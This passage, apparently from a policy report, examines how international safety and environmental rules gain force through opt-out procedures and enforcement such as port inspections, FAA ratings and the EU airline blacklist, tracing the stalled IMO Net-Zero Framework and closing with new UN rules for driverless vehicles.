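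Detention rates elsewhere vary widely. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* gives 3.53 percent, or 1,255 detentions in 35,546 inspections. Around the Black Sea, detentions came to 9.07 percent of the ships inspected, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives 0.85 percent. The authorities choose their targets, judge faults and calculate their rates differently, so these figures don't show which region gets the worst ships.

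A flag's record also affects ships that have done nothing wrong. The Paris MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists based on three years of inspections and detentions, and a ship's risk rating depends partly on which list its flag is on. Inspectors are due to board a high-risk ship every six months and a low-risk one every 36 months. Many owners can choose their flag, so a registry with a bad record may lose customers.

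This gives the large open registers a commercial reason to apply amendments they argued against at the IMO. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are not among the 30 flags with above-average detention rates in the Tokyo MOU's region. Panama is among them, but so are Japan, France and Britain. A handful of detentions can push a flag with few inspections above the average.

### No more favourable treatment

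Several conventions prevent countries from shielding their ships from a rule by never joining the treaty. They require their parties to give ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment". Risk4Sea's *Ships of Non-Parties*, which reproduces the IMO's guidance, lists such clauses in MARPOL, the 1988 SOLAS protocol and the convention on seafarers' training, among others. Ships of non-parties do not carry the treaty's certificates, so inspectors check for an equivalent level of safety and pollution control.

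The clause also limits what a state gains by opting out of a single amendment. A state that declines a MARPOL amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment, so states that accepted it can still apply the new rule to its ships in their ports. The ships escape the rule only on voyages between ports that don't apply it, and few large shipowners can get enough business on those routes alone.

Inspection can also help keep the rules current, because inspectors need to know which amendments apply. The IMO updates its inspection procedures every two years, and the latest version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to MaritimeCyprus' *IMO* (2026). The procedures are not mandatory, but the regional groups use them widely.

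The system works only on ships that come into port. The Paris MoU warns that possibly substandard ships are passing through its members' coastal waters without calling at any port. The Tokyo MOU inspected about 66 percent of the ships that visited its region in 2025. It also identified 52 ships that ports had detained at least three times within twelve months, so some owners seem to accept detention as a routine business expense.

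### Do inspections make ships safer?

In *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the Tokyo MOU says that the casualty rate in its region has fallen and correlates strongly with the detention rate. That correlation can't separate the effect of inspections from that of newer ships or better navigation equipment. The detention rate is also an ambiguous measure of success, since it rises both when ships get worse and when inspectors get stricter. It was 3.67 percent in 2015, fell to 2.31 percent in 2021, when the pandemic had cut inspections by more than a quarter, and reached 4.32 percent in 2023.

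Studies of individual ships provide better evidence. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, followed ships that Swedish authorities inspected and found over 60 percent fewer deficiencies at the next inspection. Part of that drop is probably chance, because a ship inspected at its worst will tend to look better next time anyway. The study also measures deficiencies rather than accidents. Still, it supports the modest claim that owners fix the deficiencies inspectors find.

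### Recognition of certificates

Aviation's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, puts similar pressure on states. Under Article 33, each state must accept the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that another state issues to its own aircraft and crews, if the requirements behind them at least meet ICAO's minimum standards. A state that lowers its requirements below that minimum loses the right to have its certificates and licences accepted.

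Articles 39 and 40 of the Chicago Convention limit the freedom to file differences under Article 38. A government may lawfully keep a weaker airworthiness rule, but Article 39 requires it to note on the certificate where the aircraft falls short of the international standard. Under Article 40, the aircraft can then fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. An airline may therefore lose its foreign routes because of a difference on airworthiness, even though the difference carries no penalty at home.

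The pressure does not apply to every Standard. Europe's difference on electronic flight bags concerned operating approvals for private flyers, so it gave foreign governments little reason to refuse anyone entry. The United States has filed many differences without losing access to foreign airports. Foreign governments care more about whether a regulator can keep its airlines safe than about how many Standards it has refused.

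### The American ratings

The reliability of a certificate depends on the authority that issued it. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to develop a programme for assessing foreign regulators, according to an FAA order. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that inspectors compare a regulator's laws, staff, licensing and surveillance with ICAO standards, and do not assess individual airlines. The FAA considers those standards "presumptively binding" on ICAO's members.

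The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* sets out two ratings. Category 1 means the regulator meets ICAO standards. Under Category 2, airlines already flying to the United States can keep their current services under closer surveillance but cannot add to or change them, and airlines that don't yet fly there cannot start. Either group can get around these limits by renting aircraft and crew from an approved airline.

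FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists only four of 84 entries in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of Eastern Caribbean states. This was still the latest list in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026). The low number could mean that the threat works, but the programme covers only countries whose airlines serve or want to serve the US market, including through code-sharing (selling seats on each other's flights), so it leaves out many of the weakest regulators.

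India's case shows how an ICAO finding can turn into a commercial penalty. According to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026), ICAO's auditors raised two significant safety concerns in December 2012. India had resolved them by August 2013, but they prompted the FAA to conduct its own audit that September, and the FAA downgraded India in January 2014. The main problem was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. India regained Category 1 in April 2015. Before the FAA's next visit, in November 2026, India's regulator carried out two rounds of airline inspections and planned a third.

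While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, its airlines could not open new routes to the United States, and US airlines could not sell seats on Mexican flights under code-sharing agreements (Crónica, *México, bajo la lupa de EU con nueva evaluación de seguridad aérea*, 2026). The FAA returned in August 2026 and found fault with 21 of 339 items, according to Cuarto Poder's *Mantiene México categoría 1 en seguridad aérea*. In October the transport minister promised the regulator a much larger budget as well as the 100 new staff. airliners.de's *FAA-Herabstufung* (2026) reports that he wanted to avoid another downgrade, which could come in February 2027.

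Neither country had refused an ICAO Standard, but both had failed to supervise compliance properly, which is where tacit acceptance is weakest. The cases show that a downgrade gets a government's attention, but not how many accidents it prevents. India held Category 1 when an Air India airliner crashed at Ahmedabad in 2025, killing 260 people. One crash doesn't prove the rating wrong, but a Category 1 rating clearly doesn't guarantee an airline's safety.

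### The European blacklist

The European Union publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts, and it can ban every airline from a country whose regulator it distrusts. According to the European Commission, an expert committee normally reviews the list two or three times a year. In November 2026, 154 airlines were banned, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight (KT Press, *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies*, 2026), up from 97 in December 2021 (Malay Mail, *These are the airlines you might not want to fly with*, 2021).

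The increase does not mean that aviation became much more dangerous. Tanzania, which joined the list in June 2025, accounts for 34 named airlines. Another 21 were Russian airlines that the EU banned in April 2022, which brought the total at the time to 117. Euro2day's *Μπλόκο σε 21 ρωσικές αεροπορικές εταιρίες από την Κομισιόν* reports that the Commission banned them because Russia had let its airlines fly hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. The EU's transport commissioner insisted that the ban was a safety decision and not another sanction over the war in Ukraine. The FAA also downgraded Russia that month (FAA, 2022).

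The Commission argues that countries under scrutiny often improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. That is plausible, though the Commission runs the list itself. The record of countries already on the list is less encouraging. All eleven African countries whose airlines the EU banned in December 2021 were still on it in November 2026. Kyrgyzstan got off in June 2026, twenty years after its ban began. A ban puts strong pressure on a government whose airlines earn a lot from European routes, but much less on one whose airlines were never likely to fly to Europe.

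Passengers might add to the pressure. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) cites a survey in which only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. But only 12 percent check the list before flying, so most people who would avoid a listed airline may not know when they are booking with one.

The FAA and the EU don't always agree. Suriname was in Category 1 on the FAA's list of April 2025, and the EU banned its airlines two months later. The influence of both lists also depends on the size of the market behind them. If a small country banned unsafe airlines, few foreign regulators would hire anyone in response.

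### What the WHO has instead

A few rules in the Regulations work like those in shipping, because someone at a border can check a document and delay the person or ship that lacks it. A country can require travellers from areas with yellow fever to show a vaccination certificate, and can quarantine those without one for up to six days. Ships carry sanitation certificates that port health officers inspect.

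A port can detain a defective ship until it is repaired, but most of the International Health Regulations, including the requirement to maintain disease surveillance, have no such checkpoint. If a government refuses to cooperate over a suspected outbreak, the WHO can share what it knows with other states when the risk justifies it, which puts mild pressure on the government. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, offers poorer countries grants to improve laboratories, surveillance and staffing, but it does not penalise countries that neglect them.

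In aviation, outside pressure supports the rules because a state that breaks them loses its routes, but in an outbreak it can work against them. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days. South Africa lost trade and tourism because it had followed the rules and reported promptly.

### Two payoff tables

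The payoffs below illustrate the difference. They are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell lists state A's payoff first and state B's second.

Suppose two countries can adopt the same air traffic system. Adopting it costs each of them 2. If both adopt it, aircraft can fly easily between them, which is worth 10 to each country, so each gains 8 overall.

| Matching game | B follows the rule | B opts out |
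|---|---|---|
| **A follows the rule** | 8, 8 | −2, 0 |
| **A opts out** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B follows the rule, A gets 8 by following (a benefit of 10 minus a cost of 2) and nothing by opting out. A then has no reason to opt out, so nobody has to threaten it with punishment. The rule can still fail, because if A expects B to opt out, A does better by opting out too. A should follow only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that B will.

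An opt-out procedure helps by changing what each state expects the others to do. Under the 1960 SOLAS rule, a government that had watched several amendments stall had little reason to think others would adopt the next one. When silence counts as acceptance, a government can assume nearly everyone will be bound. An example with only two states understates the effect. If one country in a group of 190 leaves, it loses the benefit of matching all the others, while each of them loses only the benefit of matching that country.

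Now suppose the rule requires a country to report outbreaks. Reporting costs the country 6 in lost trade and travel, and early warning is worth 4 to each of the two countries.

| Free-rider game | B follows the rule | B opts out |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the rule** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A opts out** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B follows the rule, A gets 2 by following and 4 by opting out, because it still receives B's warnings. If B opts out, A gets −2 by following and 0 by opting out. Opting out is better either way, so both countries opt out and get 0, although both would have been better off following the rule. Counting silence as acceptance may bind a government that isn't paying attention, but a government that works out its interests will opt out.

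Inspections can change the payoffs in the second table. Suppose that a country that follows the rule restricts trade with one that doesn't, which lowers the outsider's payoff by 3. If B follows, A now gets 2 by following and only 1 by opting out. If B also opts out, nobody imposes the penalty, and A still does better outside. This is now a matching game, in which each country does best by making the same choice as the other. A does better by following if it thinks the chance that B will follow is more than two in three. If the penalty rises to 5, a chance of more than 40 percent is enough.

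Port State control and the no-more-favourable-treatment rule work like this penalty, but they also benefit the country that enforces them, because turning away a dangerous ship protects the port. If enforcement only cost money, every port would prefer to leave it to the others.

The tables leave out a lot, including differences in size between states and the way governments deal with each other repeatedly and may return favours or retaliate. Some rules also fit neither table. For example, Europe refused to make private aircraft carry certain documents, which saved its operators some paperwork and hurt almost nobody else.

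### Can a majority bind the minority without enforcement?

*Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) studies organisations whose members vote repeatedly and can't force each other to obey. An outvoted member carries out a decision only if the future benefits of the voting system are worth more to it than what it would gain by ignoring this vote. If members care enough about the future, the organisation can use the voting rule that would suit it best if decisions were perfectly enforced. If they don't, it does best with unanimity, under which nobody has to carry out a decision they voted against.

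Suppose that a state loses a vote, that obeying the result would leave it worse off by 6 units, and that majority voting is worth 1 unit a year more to it than unanimity. If it values each year's gain at 90 percent of the previous year's, all the future gains are worth 9 units today, so it obeys. At 80 percent, they are worth only 4, so it ignores the vote.

The result fits the WHO fairly well. The Health Assembly could adopt amendments by simple majority, but it passed the 2024 amendments by consensus, as might be expected of an organisation without enforcement. This is weak evidence, because diplomats also prefer consensus for other reasons. ICAO looks like the opposite case, since two thirds of its Council can adopt a Standard for every member state. But the result assumes there is no outside enforcement, and under ICAO other states can refuse a country's certificates and restrict its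 airlines.

Two other assumptions of the basic model fit all three agencies badly. The first is that members are alike and each expects to win some votes and lose others. A government that expects to lose on every costly issue has no future gains to protect. The second is that an outvoted member must either obey or break its word, whereas an opt-out procedure lets it legally reject the rule. This makes states more willing to accept majority voting, but it also lets them avoid a costly rule without damaging their reputation for keeping promises.

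### Does high compliance mean that the rules ask little?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states may comply with agreements because the agreements are shallow, meaning that they change little of what states would have done without them. They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who argued that states usually keep their agreements and that failures mostly come from unclear rules or weak administration. Deeper agreements, Downs and his colleagues argue, give states more to gain by cheating and need stronger enforcement.

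Many opt-out amendments seem to require little that states would not have done anyway. Few governments would have fought over the assumption that a worker on board weighs 90 kilograms. If most of the amendments that pass without objection are like this, a low number of objections is weak evidence that the procedure could work for a more demanding rule. It is hard to measure how much a rule changes what states do, though, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

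The argument also assumes that states are tempted to cheat, as in the free-rider game. In the matching game, a rule can be expensive and still need no enforcement. New radios for every airliner would cost a great deal, but an airline that kept its old ones would gain nothing because it could not talk to controllers. High compliance with such a rule is a real achievement, even without enforcement.

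Oil pollution offers a better test, because the same governments used two kinds of rule for the same problem. *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell 1994) compares limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea with requirements to fit equipment that reduced the discharges. Tanker operators often ignored the limits, which were hard to check far from land. They almost always fitted the equipment, although it was expensive, because inspectors could see it and ports could detain a ship without it. The case shows that high compliance does not always mean a rule is shallow, but it also supports the claim that a costly rule needs enforcement.

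The WHO's record is harder to fit to either side. Many states were late in building their core capacities, as Downs and his colleagues would predict for a demanding duty with no enforcement behind it. Poverty and weak administration explain part of the delay, as the Chayeses would say. But most governments that restricted travel in early 2020 failed at first to send the WHO their reasons, a clear duty that took little effort and was well within the abilities of rich countries. An inspector at the next port may question a ship's crew about an expired certificate, but no border official was checking whether governments had reported to the WHO.

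## What happens when a rule is costly and powerful states oppose it?

About four fifths of the governments that voted in April 2025 supported the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, a plan to make ships pay for part of their greenhouse gas emissions. By December 2026 the IMO had twice postponed adopting it. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition and delayed the framework without sending the IMO a formal objection.

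### What the framework would require of ships

The framework would form a new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, on air pollution. It would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 percent of international shipping's emissions. According to the IMO, each ship would report its fuel intensity every year, meaning the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy, from the fuel's extraction to its use on board. The current average is 93.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule.

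*Q&A* (Gabbatiss, 2025) describes two targets that ships would face. The easier one would require them to cut fuel intensity by 4 percent in 2028 and 30 percent in 2035, and the stricter one by 17 percent and 43 percent. A ship would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the easier target and $100 for each tonne between the two. Instead of paying the $380 charge, it could use surplus units from cleaner ships. The payments would go into a fund that rewards ships using the cleanest fuels and helps developing countries with the transition.

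Under the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, a ship burning ordinary fuel oil at the average intensity in 2028 would pay about $105 per tonne of fuel. Each tonne contains about 40,000 megajoules. The ship would exceed the easier target by 3.7 grams of emissions per megajoule, or 149 kilograms per tonne of fuel, which would cost $56.70. The gap between the two targets is another 12.1 grams per megajoule, or 485 kilograms per tonne of fuel, which would cost $48.50. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) gives an average price of about $825 per tonne for a common low-sulphur fuel oil, so the charge would add roughly 13 percent to the ship's fuel bill. By 2035 the charge would be about $475 per tonne of fuel at the same emissions prices, although the IMO planned to review those prices before then.

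Researchers at University College London expected the framework to raise $11–12 billion a year at first. According to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*, they also estimated that it would increase the cost of transporting the world's trade by around 5 percent in 2028 and by at least 20 percent by 2035, depending on how strict the rules became. Few amendments to ship safety rules have cost nearly as much.

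### The April vote and the American campaign

Singapore proposed the framework's two-tier design as a compromise. Pacific island states and many others wanted a flat levy on every tonne of emissions, while China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa preferred tradable credits. The United States left the talks halfway through the week, calling efforts to price emissions "blatantly unfair". Saudi Arabia then asked for a vote, and the IMO's environment committee approved the text on 11 April 2025. Approval allowed the IMO to circulate the text for adoption in October, which would require a two-thirds majority.

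| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, to approve the framework | 63 | 16 | 24 or 25 (reports differ) |
| October 2025, to adjourn for one year | 57 | 49 | 21 |

The United States stepped up its campaign that summer. On 12 August four cabinet secretaries called the framework a global carbon tax in the US Department of Energy's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025). They warned other governments that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the measure passed, as E&E News' *Rubio threatens to retaliate against countries that support shipping carbon tax* reported. Shortly before the October meeting, the administration named specific penalties. The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* lists visa restrictions on crews, extra port fees, the possible blocking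 of ships from certain flags, commercial penalties and sanctions on individual officials.

Delegates from a Pacific island state told Dialogue Earth that senior US officials had also pressured several Pacific governments directly. One of Finland's representatives thought the main targets were small island states and countries with large ship registries.

### How the October meeting ended

The environment committee met from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework. On the last day Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, but Saudi Arabia called for a vote to adjourn for a year. The IMO's lawyers advised that a procedural motion is voted on first, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*. According to a summary by the lawyers Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell (2025), Singapore made the motion and Saudi Arabia only requested a vote. The motion passed by eight votes,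 so the committee did not vote on adoption.

China and India, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay. Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus, which had also supported it, abstained, according to the engine makers' association CIMAC (2025). According to India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, UCL researchers took such changes as evidence that the American threats had worked.

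The threats probably swayed some governments, especially small ones that depend on trade with the United States. They are a less convincing explanation for China, which has resisted much heavier American pressure. Some delegates also had their own reasons to want more time, and a government could vote for a delay without opposing the framework. Dominica's representative feared that higher freight costs would raise prices in Caribbean countries that import most of what they consume, and he and Papua New Guinea's delegate wanted to know who would receive the fund's money.

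Only the 108 parties to Annex VI may vote on an amendment to it, but 127 countries took part in the vote to adjourn. At least 19 of them therefore had no vote on the framework itself. The margin was only eight, so they could have decided whether the framework came to a vote.

### Why the acceptance procedure could decide the outcome

On the second day of the October meeting, the United States asked the committee to require explicit acceptance. *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, in Lloyd's List, describes the debate that followed. A simple majority would probably have been enough to approve the change.

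Opponents would need objections from 36 parties, or from parties with half of the world's tonnage, to stop the framework under tacit acceptance, whereas 37 parties could stop it under explicit acceptance by doing nothing.

Requiring each government to send the IMO a letter of acceptance would also have made threats much easier to carry out. A government that accepts an amendment by silence does nothing that another country can single out for punishment. With letters, the United States would have known exactly which governments to penalise, and a small state could have avoided trouble by not sending one.

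Explicit acceptance would also have upset the framework's timetable, which had fixed dates, with the first year of monitoring to begin on 1 January 2028. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, warned that if acceptances arrived slowly, some requirements might have become retroactive by the time the framework entered into force.

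The United States argued that a slower procedure suited a measure that divided the membership and could harm trade. It called tacit acceptance a tactic to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal". Supporters, led by Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the EU states, replied that MARPOL amendments had used tacit acceptance for over fifty years and that nobody had questioned its use for this measure until that day. India called the existing procedure crucial, and Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, feared that explicit acceptance would cause a delay of years or even decades.

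The American argument had some basis in MARPOL's history, since Annex VI entered into force through ratification. But 54 MARPOL parties are still outside that annex, which makes it hard to believe the claim that explicit acceptance would leave the IMO's timetable unchanged.

Most speakers wanted to keep tacit acceptance. The committee's chair referred the matter to a drafting group, which left both options in the text, according to LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025). The committee came close to voting on the procedure but adjourned first. Supporters of the framework could easily have lost the vote, since China appeared to favour explicit acceptance and a government could vote for it while still claiming to support the framework. BIMCO took some comfort from the outcome, because without a decision there was no precedent for later amendments.

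In Lloyd's List's *What are the procedural options for the Net-Zero Framework?*, the scholars Christiaan De Beukelaer and Beatriz Martinez Romera call adoption under explicit acceptance the "zombie" outcome, because the IMO would have adopted a framework that might never enter into force. They consider this worse than rejection, which would at least let governments start drafting an alternative.

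### Does a price on emissions belong in a technical annex?

Opponents also objected to putting the price in a MARPOL annex. The annexes contain rules on equipment, fuel and discharges, and several states thought that a fund collecting billions of dollars went beyond the convention's scope. MARPOL requires an amendment to relate to the substance of its annex, which gives them a possible legal basis for objecting. In November 2026, several delegations were still arguing that any mechanism with mandatory contributions falls outside Annex VI.

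The IMO's legal division had advised that the parties could put an economic measure in MARPOL. The IMO also disputes that the framework is a tax, because ships would pay only for emissions above a limit, cleaner ships could earn credits, and the money would go to the fund instead of national treasuries. Supporters can add that ships could pay instead of complying. A fuel standard with no price would forbid ships to exceed the limit, which would be harsher on owners who cannot find clean fuel.

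The legal case for the framework seems stronger than the case against it. A charge based on the emissions from a ship's fuel relates to air pollution, and Annex VI already has energy-efficiency rules that aim to cut greenhouse gases. In 2018, ICAO also used one of its technical annexes to adopt a scheme that makes airlines pay for emissions.

The opponents have a better argument about consent. Parliaments that approved rules on sulphur in ship fuel did not obviously agree to a fund that raises $11 billion a year, and raising money is the power legislatures guard most closely. Seven governments rejected the 2024 health amendments because their parliaments had not yet voted, even though those amendments created no charge. A MARPOL party could protect its parliament's right to decide by requiring its own express approval before an amendment binds it, though other parties' ports could still apply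 the rules to its ships.

### The second postponement

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework entirely. According to the National Law Review (2026), it wanted rules that avoided mandates and left every type of fuel available, including conventional oil. Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and five other states argued that any measure should be based on consensus.

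The committee met from 27 April to 1 May and left the framework unchanged, but allowed governments to propose new amendments. According to Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates*, observers thought slightly more than half of the voting countries supported the plan, which would have been enough for an ordinary committee decision but not for adoption.

Tacit acceptance was still working normally for an uncontroversial change to the same annex. At the same session, the committee adopted a new area of stricter air pollution limits in the north-east Atlantic. This had been in the same package as the framework in October, so the adjournment had delayed it too. The limits are due to enter into force on 1 September 2027, sixteen months after adoption.

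An IMO working group met in the first week of September. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that Liberia wanted to link the rules to the supply and price of clean fuels, and that China's proposal for reward payments received broad support. Other delegations "robustly rejected" Japan's proposal to let shipowners direct their own contributions. Observers estimated that at least two thirds of states supported a central system for setting and collecting the emissions price. But the group postponed several issues and did not produce a final text.

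The group met again from 23 to 27 November with nearly 1,400 registered participants, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), and again failed to agree on a text. The committee then met from 30 November. It had reserved Friday 4 December for resuming the adjourned session and voting on adoption, but on the first morning, while negotiations were still under way, it extended its ordinary meeting into that day, which ruled out a vote.

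Parts of the industry were also ready to give up the original text. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay*, reports that 107 shipping organisations asked for a pragmatic alternative drawing on the competing proposals, because they were worried about facing a patchwork of national and regional rules without a global one. The United States still preferred a voluntary, incentive-based scheme.

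On 4 December governments postponed adoption until October 2027, Arab News reported. They also approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline replaces the two targets with a single target that would later split in two, but does not specify when or at what level. It also adds an "invest compliance option", based on an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A company whose ships missed the target could invest in cleaner shipping and keep the returns, instead of paying into the fund. Delegations had rejected a similar Japanese idea in September.

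Changing the text would delay compliance from 2028, the date under the original framework, to 2030. The IMO must circulate an amendment at least six months before the committee can adopt it, so governments would have to approve the new version in April 2027 for adoption in October 2027. It could then enter into force in February 2029 at the earliest. The original framework remains formally available, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, considers its adoption in that form increasingly unlikely.

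The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries still supported the core design in December and that a handful prevented progress. MARPOL's voting rules don't let a handful of countries stop an amendment, but they can do so when the majority prefers consensus to a vote. The IMO's Secretary-General had opened the meeting by asking for a measure "agreed by all". Supporters may also have doubted that they still had a two-thirds majority. Tuvalu, which had already accepted the framework as a compromise, threatened to take its case to international courts.

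### Aviation's carbon-offsetting scheme

ICAO's Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) makes airlines buy credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, to compensate for growth in international aviation's emissions above a baseline. The ICAO Council adopted it in June 2018 as a new volume of Annex 16, which covers environmental protection.

The hardest fight began in 2012, when the European Union tried to charge airlines for emissions on all flights to and from its airports. China told its airlines not to comply, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines to take part. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents, and governments moved the issue to ICAO. In 2016 the ICAO Assembly agreed on a much gentler scheme, under which offsetting is voluntary until the end of 2026 and then compulsory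 for most states with large aviation sectors.

China, India, Russia and Brazil did not volunteer, and the scheme let them stay out without filing a difference. Airlines must offset emissions on a route only if the countries at both ends take part, so a flight from Paris to Beijing is exempt whether a French or a Chinese airline operates it. This kept competition fair between airlines but left much of the growth in air traffic outside the scheme.

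EU countries did file differences, but to protect a stricter rule. They wanted to keep charging flights within Europe under the EU's own emissions trading system, which costs airlines far more than CORSIA does. Their differences had little effect on anyone else.

CORSIA survived partly because it has required so little of airlines. In 2020, after the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, the Council raised the baseline at the airlines' request, and they had nothing to offset for 2021 to 2023. According to Gabbatiss, the framework's price of $380 a tonne was about 100 times the average CORSIA credit price in 2022 and 20 times the price in April 2025, which implies credit prices of roughly $4 and $19.

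The compulsory phase starts in January 2027. China and Russia have both recorded reservations about the scheme, so they may file differences then or fail to apply it.

### Norway and the whaling moratorium

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling also has an opt-out procedure. The International Whaling Commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority. A government that objects within 90 days is exempt until it withdraws its objection, but the change still applies to all the others, however many governments object.

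In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Many of the votes came from countries that had recently joined and had no whaling industry. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, though Peru soon withdrew its objection.

Norway stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season but kept its objection to the moratorium, and it resumed hunting minke whales in 1993. The United States formally found that Norway was undermining it, which allowed President Clinton to restrict trade, but he chose not to. In recent years Norway has caught roughly 400 to 600 whales annually without breaking the convention. The moratorium still ended most of the world's commercial whaling because the other members remained bound by it.

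Pressure on Japan was more effective. Japan agreed to withdraw its objection after the United States threatened to cut Japanese boats' access to fish in American waters, and it was bound by the moratorium from 1988. It continued whaling under an exception for scientific research, but in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Iceland, which had not objected in 1982, left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium.

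### Why nobody used a blocking threshold

No opponent defeated any of these rules by collecting enough objections, but the reasons differ. The whaling convention has no blocking threshold, so we can't tell from it whether states would have used one. Stopping CORSIA would have taken a majority of ICAO's members, which is close to impossible, and negotiators had already softened the text for the states most likely to object.

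The Net-Zero Framework is the only one of the three where opponents had a realistic chance of reaching the objection threshold. The United States has a small merchant fleet, so it would have needed either 36 parties or several of the largest registries to object. Persuading governments to postpone a vote was much easier than getting them to formally object to a climate measure. The threshold probably still influenced the campaign, because the tonnage test gave opponents a reason to seek the support of countries with large registries before adoption.

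How hard a state fights a rule before adoption also depends on what it would gain by opting out. Norway could ignore the whaling moratorium because it hunts in its own waters, where it needs nobody's permission. China could stay out of CORSIA because its absence also exempted its competitors on the same routes. An American objection to the Net-Zero Framework would have achieved very little, because foreign ships carry most of America's seaborne trade and would have had to pay anyway, and ports in other countries could have applied the rules to American ships. To avoid most of the framework's costs, the United States had to stop it for everyone.

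Some of the pressure, however, came after adoption and did not involve exit. The airlines won their easier baseline by going back to the Council two years after it adopted CORSIA. To strengthen the whaling rule, the United States pressed Japan to drop its objection after the vote. The United States has therefore threatened economic penalties both to defend one international rule and to stop another.

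Rules sometimes take effect even though powerful states voted against them. In July 2011 the IMO's environment committee adopted the first energy-efficiency rules for ships, also as an amendment to Annex VI, by 49 votes to 5. China and Saudi Arabia voted against them. The rules entered into force under tacit acceptance in January 2013. They were far cheaper than the Net-Zero Framework, since their design standards applied only to new ships and they did not charge ships for emissions.

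## Have such procedures already made safety rules for AI-driven vehicles and ships?

Such procedures have nearly made safety rules for AI-driven cars, but not yet for ships. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. One version becomes binding at the end of January 2027 unless enough governments object. The IMO adopted a code for autonomous ships a month earlier, but it is voluntary, and the IMO expects a binding version in 2032.

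### What the driving rules ask of manufacturers

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), although countries from every continent take part. Its older regulations cover parts such as brakes, lights and tyres. The new rules cover automated driving systems, which do all the steering, accelerating, braking and signalling. The new rules apply to cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules.

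A regulator can test a brake by measuring how far a car travels before it stops. No short list of tests can cover everything a driverless car may meet on the road, so the new rules make the manufacturer show that its system is safe. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the main duties:

- The company needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and dealing with hazards from the design stage until the vehicle goes out of use. Auditors check these procedures.
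- It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
- It must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.
- After sale, it must monitor how the vehicles perform and report the results. Each vehicle must also store safety data that investigators can examine.

The manufacturer presents its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. For example, it might claim that the car can avoid a pedestrian who steps out at night, break that claim into parts, such as detecting the person and braking in time, and attach test results for each.

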